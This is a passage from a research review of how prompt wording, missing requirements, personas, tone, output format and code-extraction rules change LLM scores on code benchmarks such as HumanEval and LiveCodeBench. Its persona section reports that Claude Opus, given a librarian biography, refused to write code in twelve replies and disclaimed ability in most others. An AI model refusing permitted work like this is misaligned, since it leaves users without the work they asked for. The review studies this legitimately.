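In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) replaced a growing share of a prompt's characters with those on neighboring keys, replaced a growing share of its words with synonyms, or had a model paraphrase it more and more freely. They tested four older models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

They compared the structure of the resulting programs with that of programs from the original prompt, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). Typing errors reduced similarity quickly, to about 0.3 when they affected 60% of the characters and the text was close to unreadable. With synonyms, similarity dropped when the first 10% of the words were replaced, then declined slowly. At the highest replacement rates, it was still above 0.6 for Gemini and just below 0.5 for GPT-4o mini and Claude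 3 Haiku. Paraphrasing had a similar effect to synonyms.

None of these results measure correctness. Two programs can solve `longest_run` with very different loops, and a single wrong character can break a program that is otherwise identical to a correct one. A model can write a different program that still passes, so the results are compatible with Akli and colleagues' finding that a few typing errors barely affect the average score.

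How much the programs changed also depended on the kind of task. They changed least for 20 old LeetCode exercises, which the models had probably seen in training, more for 20 exercises published in March 2025, and most for 22 open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote. On the open-ended tasks, similarity was only about 0.7 even when the prompt hadn't changed, and it fell below 0.5 after changes to 10% of the text.

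Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 returned noticeably different programs for identical prompts, even at temperature 0. Akli and colleagues ran each prompt once and assumed that a repeat would give the same result. If GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 also vary between runs, some of their gains and losses on LiveCodeBench would have occurred without any edit to the prompts. Running the original prompts twice would show how many.

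### Missing requirements and brittle models

A model that fails when the description omits a necessary requirement isn't necessarily brittle, as with the deleted empty-list example in `longest_run`. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a companion paper by Akli and colleagues, includes an MBPP problem whose solution is a function that sorts a matrix "in ascending order according to the sum of its rows". Without the words "in ascending order", a program that sorts in descending order matches the description but fails the tests. Most programmers would guess ascending order, but other missing requirements have no obvious default.

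Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether models settle on one reading of an unclear task. They sampled ten programs per task from each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. With altered task descriptions from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong for 23% to 55% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration. With the original descriptions, this happened for about 10% of tasks.

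One of those original descriptions asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the tests accept only the largest whole number, a requirement missing from the description. Claude's reading was reasonable, so the failure reflects a gap in the benchmark rather than brittleness in the model.

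Restoring the missing information also recovered many of the lost points. GPT-4.1-mini could ask questions when its programs disagreed with one another, and a second model answered them using the intended solution. This raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on unclear HumanEval+ tasks from 71.4% to 82.9%, close to the 84.1% it had scored with the original descriptions. On incomplete MBPP+ tasks, its score rose from 32.7% to 51.3%, still far below the original 75.8%. GPT-4.1-mini asked no questions when all its programs were based on the same misreading of the task.

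Some of the losses on damaged prompts may reflect real weaknesses in the models. The altered `intersperse` prompt keeps an example in which inserting 4 into [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 4, 2, 4, 3]. A programmer could recover the missing rule from that example, so a model that appends the 4 to the end of the list has ignored evidence in the prompt. Separating such failures from those caused by missing information would require sorting the deletions by whether the remaining text still determines the answer, and none of these studies reports scores that way.

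### Why the benchmarks react differently

LiveCodeBench problems usually contain a prose description, limits on the input, the input and output format, and several examples. These parts often repeat the same information. One problem asks for the smallest sum of a list of n "distinct positive integers" in which no two numbers add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", negative numbers would be allowed and there would be no smallest sum. But the examples give the answer 18 for n = 5 and k = 4, which is the sum of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. A model can infer from this that the numbers must be positive and different.

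MBPP provides some support for this explanation, because its descriptions are short and give a model little else to use when a detail is missing. In the companion paper, the same ten models lost between 5.1 and 10.8 points on MBPP when a constraint was missing. They had failed about half of the problems or more before the constraint was removed, so they had plenty of room for gains, yet losses still outweighed gains. The lack of room for gains on HumanEval therefore can't fully explain the difference between the benchmarks.

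Richter and Papadakis found a similar order with newer models. Incomplete descriptions lowered scores by 41 to 44 points on MBPP+, while unclear ones lowered them by 5 to 13 points on HumanEval+ and 2 to 3 on LiveCodeBench. However, the altered MBPP+ tasks came from a different dataset than the other two, so their edits may have removed more information. Adding examples to the same MBPP problems would be a better test of redundancy.

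Task difficulty might also matter, but the evidence is mixed. The weaker models fail many LiveCodeBench problems regardless of wording, so an edit can't lower their scores on those problems. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measured how much a description had to change before a model's code became incorrect. Models tolerated less change on more complex tasks, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't make models less sensitive to edits. The four models they tested, including Codex and Llama 2, are much older than GPT-5-mini.

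Memorization is another possible cause. A model that recognizes a HumanEval problem by its function name could fail to solve it when the name changes. But a model that has memorized a problem could also solve it from a damaged description, which would make HumanEval scores fall less. Paleyes and colleagues' results on old LeetCode exercises fit this second possibility. Memorization probably doesn't explain the small losses in Richter and Papadakis's LiveCodeBench test, because they used only problems published after the date they give as the models' knowledge cutoff.

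### From a bare signature to a full specification

In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) varied the amount of detail across a much wider range. They introduced PartialOrderEval, which gives each problem 41 prompts. The shortest contains only the function's signature and any necessary setup code. For the longest, GPT-4.1 wrote a step-by-step description based on the original prompt and the reference solution.

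The other 39 prompts are shortened versions of the longest one. Seven are summaries of 10 to 200 words, 16 keep a random selection of paragraphs, and 16 leave out a block of sentences. The order is "partial" because it doesn't rank every pair of prompts. A 50-word summary has less detail than a 100-word one, but two prompts that each keep a different 60% of the paragraphs have no clear order.

Zi and colleagues applied this to HumanEval and to two sets of 60 C++ problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming. The serial problems need an ordinary program, while the OpenMP problems need one that divides its work among several threads running at the same time. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B in percent.

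| Benchmark | Signature only | Original prompt | Summary | Full detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 28.0 | 86.6 | 92.1 (200 words) | 86.0 |
| ParEval, serial | not stated | 80.0 | 90.0 (150 words) | 98.3 |
| ParEval, OpenMP | 48.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 (200 words) | 96.7 |

On HumanEval, the score rose steeply to 79.9% with 50 words and 86.0% with 100. Beyond that, more detail made little consistent difference. The model solved ten fewer problems with the full description than with the 200-word summary. The researchers suggest that long prompts may introduce redundancy or overload the model, but they don't report how many problems went from solved to unsolved and how many went the other way, so the drop could be due to chance.

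On ParEval, the score kept rising as the task description became more detailed. Full detail added 30 points to the original OpenMP score, equivalent to 18 of the 60 problems. The smaller Qwen models and the Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, showed similar trends.

Those gains don't mean that the original ParEval prompts were unclear, because a summary can give the model part of the solution. One original prompt asks for the prefix sums of a list (the running total at each position) and gives an example. Its 25-word summary tells the model to divide the list into chunks, add up each chunk, adjust the partial results and synchronize the threads. The plans from a stronger model that Wang and colleagues supplied also gave the model part of the solution.

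The researchers also required that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B write a correct program from each full description at least 80% of the time. They rewrote or regenerated 6 serial and 19 OpenMP descriptions that fell short. This model's high scores with full detail therefore result partly from how they built the prompts.

A short task description that covers the whole task can be more useful than a longer one with parts missing. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B averaged 74.7% on HumanEval when given a random 80% of the task description's paragraphs, compared with 86.0% when given a summary of at most 100 words.

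To find out which details help, Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the contents of the summaries. Nearly all the summaries stated the goal, even the shortest. As the word limit rose, more of them described the input and output, the core behavior, edge cases and implementation steps. Scores rose too, but the researchers didn't add or remove one type of detail on its own, so their data can't show which type caused the gains.

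### What failing prompts lacked

Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, started instead with prompts that failed. They ran four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on BigCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and selected the tasks that a model failed in all ten attempts. They then showed the model its test errors and gave it up to five rounds to fix the code. If it succeeded, they asked it to write a better prompt, and accepted that prompt if it led to a correct program in at least one of ten new attempts.

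The researchers examined 627 of the repaired prompts by hand to see what the models had added or changed. A prompt could contain several kinds of change.

| Change | Share of repaired prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Details of the algorithm, such as a formula or definition | 57% |
| Input and output format, including special cases | 44% |
| More examples | 24% |
| Conditions that the result must meet | 23% |
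| Required libraries and their purpose | 19% |
| Exceptions and error messages | 12% |
| Firmer language, such as "must" instead of "should" | 9% |
| Conditions that the input must meet | 7% |
| Consistent names for variables | 3% |
| Both branches of a condition stated in full | 1% |

Many of the additions were requirements that couldn't be inferred from the original prompt. One MBPP+ task is to convert a decimal number to binary, and the repaired prompt adds that negative numbers need a minus sign. One BigCodeBench task is to draw a plot, and the repaired prompt specifies the exact labels on both axes. The researchers excluded additions that they thought a developer could know only from reading the tests, but it is hard to tell whether additions like these fit that description.

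The percentages show what the models added, not how much each addition helped. The study didn't compare these additions with a neutral rewording, and with ten attempts per prompt, some tasks might have passed after any change to the text. The models produced a working prompt in only 690 (29%) of the 2,369 cases in which they had always failed. The remaining cases may have required more programming ability, or information that five rounds of test errors didn't reveal.

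### Worked examples and their explanations

Several older studies removed worked examples from the task description. Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023), in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, found that without them a version of Codex fell from 49.4% to 41.4% on HumanEval and from 60.1% to 48.8% on MBPP. MBPP's descriptions had no examples, so the researchers had first added three to each. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes DeepMind's system for programming contests, removing the examples hurt performance less than removing the description of the task, and removing the specification of the input and output hurt it most.

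Contest problems often include a short explanation of why an example's output is correct. No published study seems to have removed only that explanation. Mouselinos and colleagues deleted whole examples, and the AlphaCode experiment removed the entire example section. In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023), GPT-4 simplified whole problem statements before solving them, which lowered its accuracy on the easiest group of problems only slightly, from 11.54% to 11.14%.

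Explanations of examples could help or hurt performance. An explanation might be the only place where a rule becomes clear, or it might distract the model, as Akli and colleagues suspect the overflow warning does in the road problem. To test this directly, researchers could keep each example's input and output, delete the explanation that follows, and report results separately for problems where the explanation contains information found nowhere else.

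## What do persona, tone and output format do, alone and together?

Prompts often include text that doesn't describe the task, such as a threat, a persona for the model to adopt or a demand for JSON. In the available tests, no persona reliably raised correctness, and most tones made no measurable difference. Threats may lower scores slightly in some open models. The output format changed average scores by several points in OpenAI's older GPT-4o models but hardly at all in GPT-4.1. When a prompt combines several of these parts, the combined effect isn't always the sum of the separate effects.

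### Threats, flattery and favors

*Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test of how tone affects code generation. The researchers wrote prompts based on seven ways of influencing a colleague, taken from an organizational psychology questionnaire. One prompt flatters the model ("I really admire your skill in coding"), another promises credit in exchange for a solution, and others ask for a personal favor or cite official policy. Two versions of a pressure prompt warn of "some very negative consequences for you". The neutral prompt just asks for a solution.

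The researchers ran the nine prompts on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and 485 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They used five open models: three Llama models with 8 billion parameters or more, a reasoning model made by training Llama on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning off. They ran the reasoning model once per prompt on each task and the other four models three times, producing about 123,000 programs for LiveCodeBench and 57,000 patches for SWE-bench.

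The table shows whether tone made a difference overall. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that tone accounts for, excluding variation due to other factors. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Outcome | p-value for tone | Partial eta squared | Largest d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench, correctness | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.25 |
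| LiveCodeBench, security warnings | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified, correctness | 0.45 | not reported | not reported |
| SWE-bench Verified, security warnings | 0.60 | not reported | not reported |

On LiveCodeBench, both pressure prompts led to fewer correct programs than the neutral prompt, with corrected p-values of 0.002 and 0.03. The other six tone prompts were also much longer than the neutral one, but none produced significantly different results from it, so extra length alone probably doesn't explain the loss.

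Deaconu and colleagues don't report pass rates for each tone, so the size of the loss is hard to judge. If the standard deviation comes from the raw results, a d of 0.25 would mean a drop of about 12 percentage points for a model that solves half the problems. But with some 5,000 programs per tone, a gap of only about 4 points would give a corrected p-value of 0.002 in a simple comparison of pass rates. This check is rough because the researchers used a more complicated statistical model, but it suggests that the average loss was a few points. The largest d may come from one model or one level of difficulty.

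All the significance tests used only the first run of each model, or about 47,000 of the 123,000 LiveCodeBench programs. That matters little for LiveCodeBench, where the study's measures changed by an average of 1.2% between runs. On SWE-bench Verified they changed by 26.6%, so a single run could easily hide a modest effect of tone. The models also did poorly on SWE-bench. Only 28% of the smallest Llama model's patches left valid Python code, compared with 57% for the best model. The SWE-bench result is therefore weak evidence that tone doesn't matter in larger tasks.

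Pressure raised the number of low-severity warnings from Bandit, a program that searches Python code for risky patterns, but this doesn't establish that the code became more dangerous. Bandit gives such a warning for every `assert` statement, for instance, so a program that checks its own results can look less secure. Contest problems also rarely involve passwords, networks or other things that an attacker could exploit.

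Deaconu and colleagues illustrate the harm from pressure with two programs that Llama 3.1 wrote for the same problem, which is to split a string into dictionary words and leave as few characters over as possible. Both programs are wrong as printed, although the paper describes the one from the neutral prompt as correct and only the one from the pressure prompt as wrong. Given the string "abcd" and a dictionary with "cd" and "abc", the best choice is "abc", which leaves one character. The neutral program returns 2 because it never considers skipping a character where a dictionary word ends. The pressure program correctly returns 1 here but fails on other inputs.

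### Prompts from anxious or confident programmers

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, changed the task description itself instead of adding a sentence before it. They had a DeepSeek model rewrite each HumanEval problem 90 times, as programmers with different personalities and emotions (including calm, excitement, stress and frustration) might write it. A third of the rewrites were light, a third moderate and a third heavy. They then tested 14 open models, with 16 programs per prompt.

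Pass rates changed by an average of 7.8 points for light rewrites, 8.2 for moderate ones and 7.8 for heavy ones. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show that emotional prompts lower scores by 8 points, and random variation alone would put them above zero. The study has no unemotional rewrites for comparison, and heavy rewrites changed scores no more than light ones, so much of the effect may come from simply rewording the task, as in Akli and colleagues' experiment with damaged descriptions.

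Ma and colleagues also rank the models by stability. The most stable, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.646. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but its maximum is 0.667, because their formula adds three stability values with weights of 1, 4 and 1 and divides by 9. The small model was therefore close to perfect stability, but models of its size solved few problems. A model that fails everything would get the top score, because no rewrite could change its results. The model with the highest pass rate, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at 82.0%, was the least stable.

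Ma and colleagues conclude that performance and stability are separate qualities because they found no significant correlation between the two. But the correlation is based on only 14 models, and its 95% interval runs from −0.875 to 0.249, so the data are also compatible with a strong tendency for better models to be less stable on this measure.

The difference in score between two tones can be smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same tone. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) ran GPT-4o ten times per tone on 570 non-programming questions. The model averaged 88.63% with sycophantic prompts and 88.47% with very polite ones. The ten very polite runs ranged from 87.72% to 89.82%, so a single run of each tone could have put either one ahead by a point or more.

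### The librarian and the engineers

Personas usually describe an expert, but they can also give a model a reason not to write code. In July 2026, Salomon, Israel and colleagues, in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then their developers' flagship models, several paragraphs of biography as a system prompt. The biographies described Maya, a thorough senior engineer; Ron, a minimalist engineer at a startup; and Linnea, a research librarian. A neutral system prompt served as the baseline. Each model did 12 tasks five times with each of the four prompts, for 480 replies in all.

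The table gives the average share of tests passed, which is a more lenient measure than pass@1.

| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Maya, thorough engineer | 86.9% | 95.7% |
| Ron, minimalist engineer | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Linnea, librarian | 67.1% | 94.5% |

Neither engineer persona raised either model's score. The baseline scores left little room for improvement, so an engineer persona could still help on harder tasks.

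With the librarian persona, Opus included a disclaimer in 55 of 60 replies, such as that it was "a research librarian, not a software developer". Twelve replies contained no code and scored zero. The average for the other 48 works out at about 84%, so the refusals account for roughly two thirds of the 25-point drop. The persona's biography doesn't mention refusing to code, and GPT-5.5 produced no disclaimers or refusals with the same biography.

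Salomon and colleagues noticed this behavior after reading the replies and had not planned to measure it. A check that allowed for the small number of tasks also found no significant difference between the two models in how personas affected correctness (p = 0.116). But disclaimers appeared in most of Opus's replies on every task, so the behavior was not confined to one or two of them.

Giving Opus the persona of Ron shortened its replies by 30%. Ron's biography mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', so Opus may have followed that hint. Many "expert" personas contain similar hints, and comparing such a persona with no persona can't show whether the hint or the rest of the persona had the effect.

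### Three formats, three personas and three levels of urgency

Real prompts often set a role, a tone and a format at once. Jadhav and colleagues tested them together in September 2026, with three options for each:

| Part of the prompt | Nothing added | Middle option | Strongest option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output format | Free-form reply | JSON object | XML tags |
| Persona | No system message | Generic developer | Senior Python developer with 15 years' experience |
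| Urgency | None | The task is important, so be thorough and accurate | Production is down and jobs are at risk |

All combinations of persona, tone and output format give 27 prompts. Jadhav and colleagues ran each one on the 164 HumanEval+ problems with five OpenAI models, which produced 22,140 programs. They requested the formats only in the prompt and didn't use the OpenAI setting that forces a model to return valid JSON.

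For JSON replies, the extraction program first tried normal parsing, then searched for the expected field, then tried to repair broken JSON, and finally treated the reply as plain text. It also corrected line breaks that the model had escaped twice, an error that otherwise made nearly every program fail. For XML, it looked inside the tags before treating the reply as plain text. For free-form replies, it looked for a markdown code block and then for a function definition. The extraction program recorded which method it used, but the paper doesn't report how often each one succeeded, so readers can't check how many failures came from extraction.

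Sensitivity to the prompt differed widely between models. The baseline here is the prompt with nothing added.

| Model | Baseline | Lowest of 27 | Highest of 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% |

The next table shows the average score for each option, in percent. Each figure covers the nine prompts that contain the option.

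| Option | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form reply | 78.1 | 83.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| JSON | 75.4 | 81.0 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| XML | 82.0 | 86.0 | 88.2 | 89.1 |
| No system message | 79.5 | 83.6 | 87.9 | 89.3 |
| Generic developer | 78.3 | 83.1 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| Senior Python developer | 77.8 | 83.9 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| No urgency | 76.6 | 80.8 | 87.7 | 88.7 |
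| Moderate urgency | 78.7 | 86.2 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| Extreme urgency | 80.2 | 83.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

The persona made the least difference. Compared with no system message, a persona of a senior developer with 15 years of experience changed the average by between −1.7 and +0.4 points, and it had no consistent advantage over a generic developer persona. The GPT-4o models scored 5 to 7 points higher with XML than with JSON, while the GPT-4.1 models' scores with the two formats were within a point of each other.

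Extreme urgency raised the average in all four models, which seems to contradict Deaconu and colleagues' finding that pressure harmed performance. The two studies used different models, problems and wording, and a threat to punish the model is different from news of an outage. The baselines may also differ, because Deaconu and colleagues' neutral prompt asks for a solution, while Jadhav and colleagues describe their user message as the urgency text, the format instruction and the function signature joined together. If it contains nothing else, the baseline prompt has no task instruction, and a sentence about urgency could help by making clear that the user wants working code.

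### How the interaction of −12.2 points arises

An *interaction* is the part of a combined effect that the sum of the separate effects does not predict. Jadhav and colleagues calculate it as

I = Y(combined) − [Y(baseline) + Δ(format) + Δ(persona) + Δ(urgency)]

where Y is a score and each Δ is the change from the baseline when the prompt adds only that part. A negative value means that the combined prompt scored below the prediction.

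The paper's largest interaction is for GPT-4o-mini with JSON output, the senior developer persona and a moderately urgent tone. The paper reports the predicted and actual scores, and the remaining values follow from its other figures.

| Prompt | Problems solved | Score | Change from baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 121 | 73.8% | |
| JSON only | 130 | 79.3% | +5.5 |
| Senior developer only | 117 | 71.3% | −2.4 |
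| Moderate urgency only | 135 | 82.3% | +8.5 |
| All three, predicted | 140 | 85.4% | +11.6 |
| All three, actual | 120 | 73.2% | −0.6 |

The combined prompt scored 73.2, compared with a predicted 85.4, so the interaction is −12.2 points. Jadhav and colleagues translate this into about 20 more failures per 164 problems than predicted, but the combined prompt solved just one problem fewer than the baseline. JSON and urgency each helped on their own, but their gains disappeared in the combined prompt.

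The paper's description of this as "super-additive degradation" can therefore mislead. GPT-4o-mini's best score, 84.8%, came from a prompt with all three additions (XML, the senior developer persona and extreme urgency), but it still counts as degradation because the predicted score was 87.8%. GPT-4o-mini's worst score, 70.1%, matches the score implied for the generic developer persona alone. Some predictions for GPT-4o reach 94.5%, but it scored no higher than 87.8% on any of the 27 prompts. Gains from different additions can't keep adding up if they help with the same problems or if the remaining problems are too hard for the model.

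The baseline score also has a disproportionate influence on the interaction, because the formula adds it twice and subtracts each of the three single-addition scores once. If GPT-4o-mini had solved 10 more problems with the baseline prompt and all other scores had stayed the same, the interaction would have been zero. All eight interactions are negative, but they share the same baseline, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

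There are signs that the baseline scores are unusually low. *ExecRepoBench* (2024) lists HumanEval+ scores of 84.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 86.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 73.8% and 79.3% here. A different harness or model version could explain part of the gap. But the averages in Jadhav and colleagues' paper point to the same place. Combined with the individual scores, they imply these results for GPT-4o-mini:

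| | No urgency | Moderate or extreme urgency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form reply | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| JSON or XML | 79.0% | 78.5% |

Scores were low only when the prompt neither expressed urgency nor requested a format, with or without a persona. Adding either one raised the scores, and adding the other as well made little further difference. Either addition may supply the missing task instruction. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may have written more prose without them, and a long explanation could have used up the 512-token reply limit before the code was complete. The paper doesn't report reply lengths or the number of truncated replies, which would help decide between these explanations.

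Jadhav and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the interactions. In the two comparisons they report for this combined prompt, 26 and 28 problems switched between solved and failed. If similar numbers switch between the other prompts, the standard error of the interaction is about 6 points, twice that of a comparison between two prompts. The 95% interval then runs from roughly −24 to 0 points. Since this was the largest interaction, its true size is probably smaller than 12 points. The pattern in the last table is more reliable because it draws on all 27 prompts.

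The GPT-4.1 models had average interactions of +1.7 and +1.3 points. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that training in following instructions made these models resistant to combined constraints. GPT-4.1's score may also just have had less room to change. The model solved only two more problems with its best prompt than with the baseline prompt, so there were no large gains to lose when additions were combined. A harder benchmark would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

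### Why did o3-mini score so low without additions?

The reasoning model o3-mini solved 98 problems (59.8%) with the baseline prompt and 150 (91.5%) with its best prompt. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that JSON and XML give the model a template that complements its hidden reasoning. But they also report that every prompt with at least one addition scored between 77% and 92%, including those that added only a persona or only urgency, neither of which provides a template. Their suggestion therefore doesn't explain why the baseline scored so much lower than all the other prompts.

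Chance can't explain the 52-problem gap. The study ran o3-mini at temperature 1 and took one program per problem, so its score would vary between runs. (The paper describes all 22,140 programs as greedily decoded, but this doesn't apply to o3-mini's 4,428.) Even with generous assumptions, the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of only about 7 problems.

Problems with extracting the code are a more likely explanation. JSON and XML replies put the code in a labeled place, while a free-form reply could contain several code blocks or only the function body. If o3-mini often replied in a form that the extraction program wasn't built to handle, correct code would have counted as a failure. A persona or an urgent tone could have changed the form of the reply.

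The limit of 4,096 tokens, which covered both the model's hidden reasoning and its reply, might also have contributed. If the bare signature led the model to reason for longer, it could have run out of tokens before finishing the code. Or it might have replied with an explanation or a question because nothing asked it to write the function.

The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but all of them are more plausible than a real inability to solve the problems. *ExecRepoBench* reports that the earlier reasoning model o1-mini scored 90.2% on the same benchmark. Reading the 66 failed baseline replies would probably show which explanations are correct. Until someone does, the rise to 91.5% is poor evidence that asking for JSON or XML makes a reasoning model better at programming.

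### An older test with 32 combinations

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) had already found combined techniques disappointing in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, published in December 2024. They built the CodePromptEval dataset from 221 Python tasks in CoderEval. They switched five additions to the prompt on or off, giving 32 prompts per task, and ran GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small three times on each.

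| Addition | What the prompt contained |
| --- | --- |
| Signature | The function's name and parameters |
| Few-shot examples | Two sample inputs with their outputs |
| Packages | The packages available to the function |
| Persona | A developer who follows best practices and writes simple, clean code |
| Step-by-step reasoning | A request to think carefully and explain the answer |

The examples in this study are sample calls to the function, not other problems with their solutions. Like the function's signature, they are part of the task description.

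GPT-4o's scores ranged from 47.1% with only the request for reasoning to 57.5% with the signature and examples. That is a difference of about 23 tasks, though comparing the best and worst of 32 prompts exaggerates it somewhat. The signature clearly improved scores in all three models, and the examples did in GPT-4o and Llama 3. The persona, the request for reasoning and the list of packages had no significant effect on correctness in any of the models.

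Combining more additions rarely helped. The prompt with all five scored below the prompt with only the signature and examples. Adding both examples and a request for reasoning to the signature raised the score by only 0.1 points. Khojah and colleagues suggest that the signature and the examples overlap, because both show what the function receives and returns. Without either, a model has to guess the number and order of the arguments, and a wrong guess fails the tests even if the rest of the program is right.

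The wording of an addition to the prompt also mattered. When a draft prompt said that the function "uses" certain packages, the models made errors by using the wrong ones. The researchers reduced these errors by saying instead that the function had access to the packages but didn't necessarily use them. A test of "package information" therefore measures the effect of one particular wording, as does a test of a persona or a tone.

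The persona did improve code style. Programs that passed the tests had fewer *code smells* (signs of poor style, such as missing documentation or unused arguments) when the prompt included the persona, the package list or the request for reasoning. This persona explicitly describes clean code, so the improvement may come from that instruction rather than the role.

### What one-factor tests can predict

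A one-factor test, which adds a single part to a prompt and measures the change, shows only whether that part helps in that prompt. In GPT-4o-mini, for example, adding JSON to the baseline raised the score by 5.5 points, but averaged over all the personas and levels of urgency, JSON prompts scored 2.7 points below free-form prompts.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) distinguishes *separate effects*, which hold the other treatments at one setting, from *main effects*, which average over their settings. Jadhav and colleagues call both "main effects". A developer whose prompt already contains a persona and urgent language needs the separate effect of JSON in that prompt, which neither the baseline test nor the average provides.

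One-factor tests are safer when every tested prompt gives nearly the same score. In GPT-4.1, adding up the separate effects predicted the combined scores closely on average, but two of the eight combinations with all three additions scored more than 2 points below their predictions. The tests are least reliable when the baseline has a defect that several additions can repair, because each addition then looks useful on its own, although one would be enough. Similarly, the longer system prompts in Java helped most when the prompt also contained examples that had lowered the scores.

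Each optional part doubles the number of prompts to test, so ten parts give 1,024. A *fractional factorial design* reduces the work by testing a balanced selection of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used one to study five changes to the design of small language models. It tested 16 of the 32 combinations and ran each one twice to check whether interactions reappeared. The same approach would work for prompts, but it makes some effects impossible to tell apart, so researchers have to decide in advance which interactions they are willing to miss.

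Someone who has already settled on a prompt can instead remove one part at a time and rerun the benchmark. With three additions, that takes four prompts rather than 27. This measures what each part contributes in the prompt people will use, though it doesn't reveal every interaction.

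## When is a low score a failure to read the answer?

A prompt can lower a score just by changing the layout of the replies, because the harness may then extract the wrong text from a correct answer. The saved replies usually show whether this has happened.

### One correct program, three results

Suppose a model gives this reply to the `longest_run` problem:

    Here is the function:

    ```python
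    def longest_run(values: list) -> int:
        best = run = 0
        for i, v in enumerate(values):
            run = run + 1 if i and v == values[i - 1] else 1
            best = max(best, run)
        return best
    ```

    For example, this prints 3:

    ```python
    print(longest_run([4, 4, 7, 7, 7, 1]))
    ```

The function is correct, but the result depends on the extraction rule.

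| Extraction rule | What the harness runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take everything between the first two rows of backticks | The word `python`, then the function | Crash: `python` is not defined |
| Take the last code block and add it to the original prompt | The header and docstring, then the sample call | Wrong answer: `None` instead of 3 |
| Take the first block that defines `longest_run`, without its label | The function | Pass |

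The word after the opening backticks labels the language. The first rule leaves it in the program, where Python treats it as an undefined variable, and the program stops before it reaches the function. A syntax check would miss this error because a line containing only a name is valid Python.

The second rule's mistake is harder to detect. The rule appends the reply to the prompt, which makes sense for a base model. But Python accepts a function that contains only a docstring, and such a function returns `None`. The log then records a program that ran and gave the wrong answer, just as it would for a real programming error.

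### Other ways to lose a correct program

The opposite mistake is to test the reply on its own when the model has written only the body of the function, which is not a valid program without its header. A solution tested on its own can also crash because it lacks an import line or a helper function from the prompt. *PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) found that 14% of HumanEval prompts include import lines and four prompts contain a finished helper function for the solution to call.

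JSON adds a problem with line breaks. A JSON string represents a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n, which the parser turns into a real line break. If the model writes two backslashes, the parser leaves one backslash and the n, and the whole program ends up on a single line. Jadhav and colleagues had to correct this error. Replacing every such pair with a line break is risky, because a program can contain the same two characters on purpose. In `text.split("\n")`, the replacement would split the string across two lines and create a new syntax error. It is safer to decode the text a second time only when the program contains no real line breaks.

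Code blocks can also end in the wrong place. In Markdown, a row of backticks with no label closes the open block if it is at least as long as the row that opened it. When a model wraps its whole reply in one block and puts a code example inside, the end of the example can close the outer block too early. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) wrote 4,179 prompts to provoke such errors in nine models. In 38% of the complete replies to the main prompts, the content passed their checks but the block boundaries were wrong.

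That figure is not an error rate for code benchmarks, because many of the prompts called for nested blocks and the content checks covered headings and code blocks without running any programs. The problem is still worth checking for, since the models wrapped 37% of their replies in an outer block when the prompt had no instruction about wrapping.

A correctly extracted program can still fail by exceeding the time limit. On one HumanEval problem, Thureck and colleagues measured running times of 1.8 to 17.4 seconds for 24 of GPT-4o's programs, and some of these slow programs passed. The slowest would have failed under EvalScope's default four-second limit.

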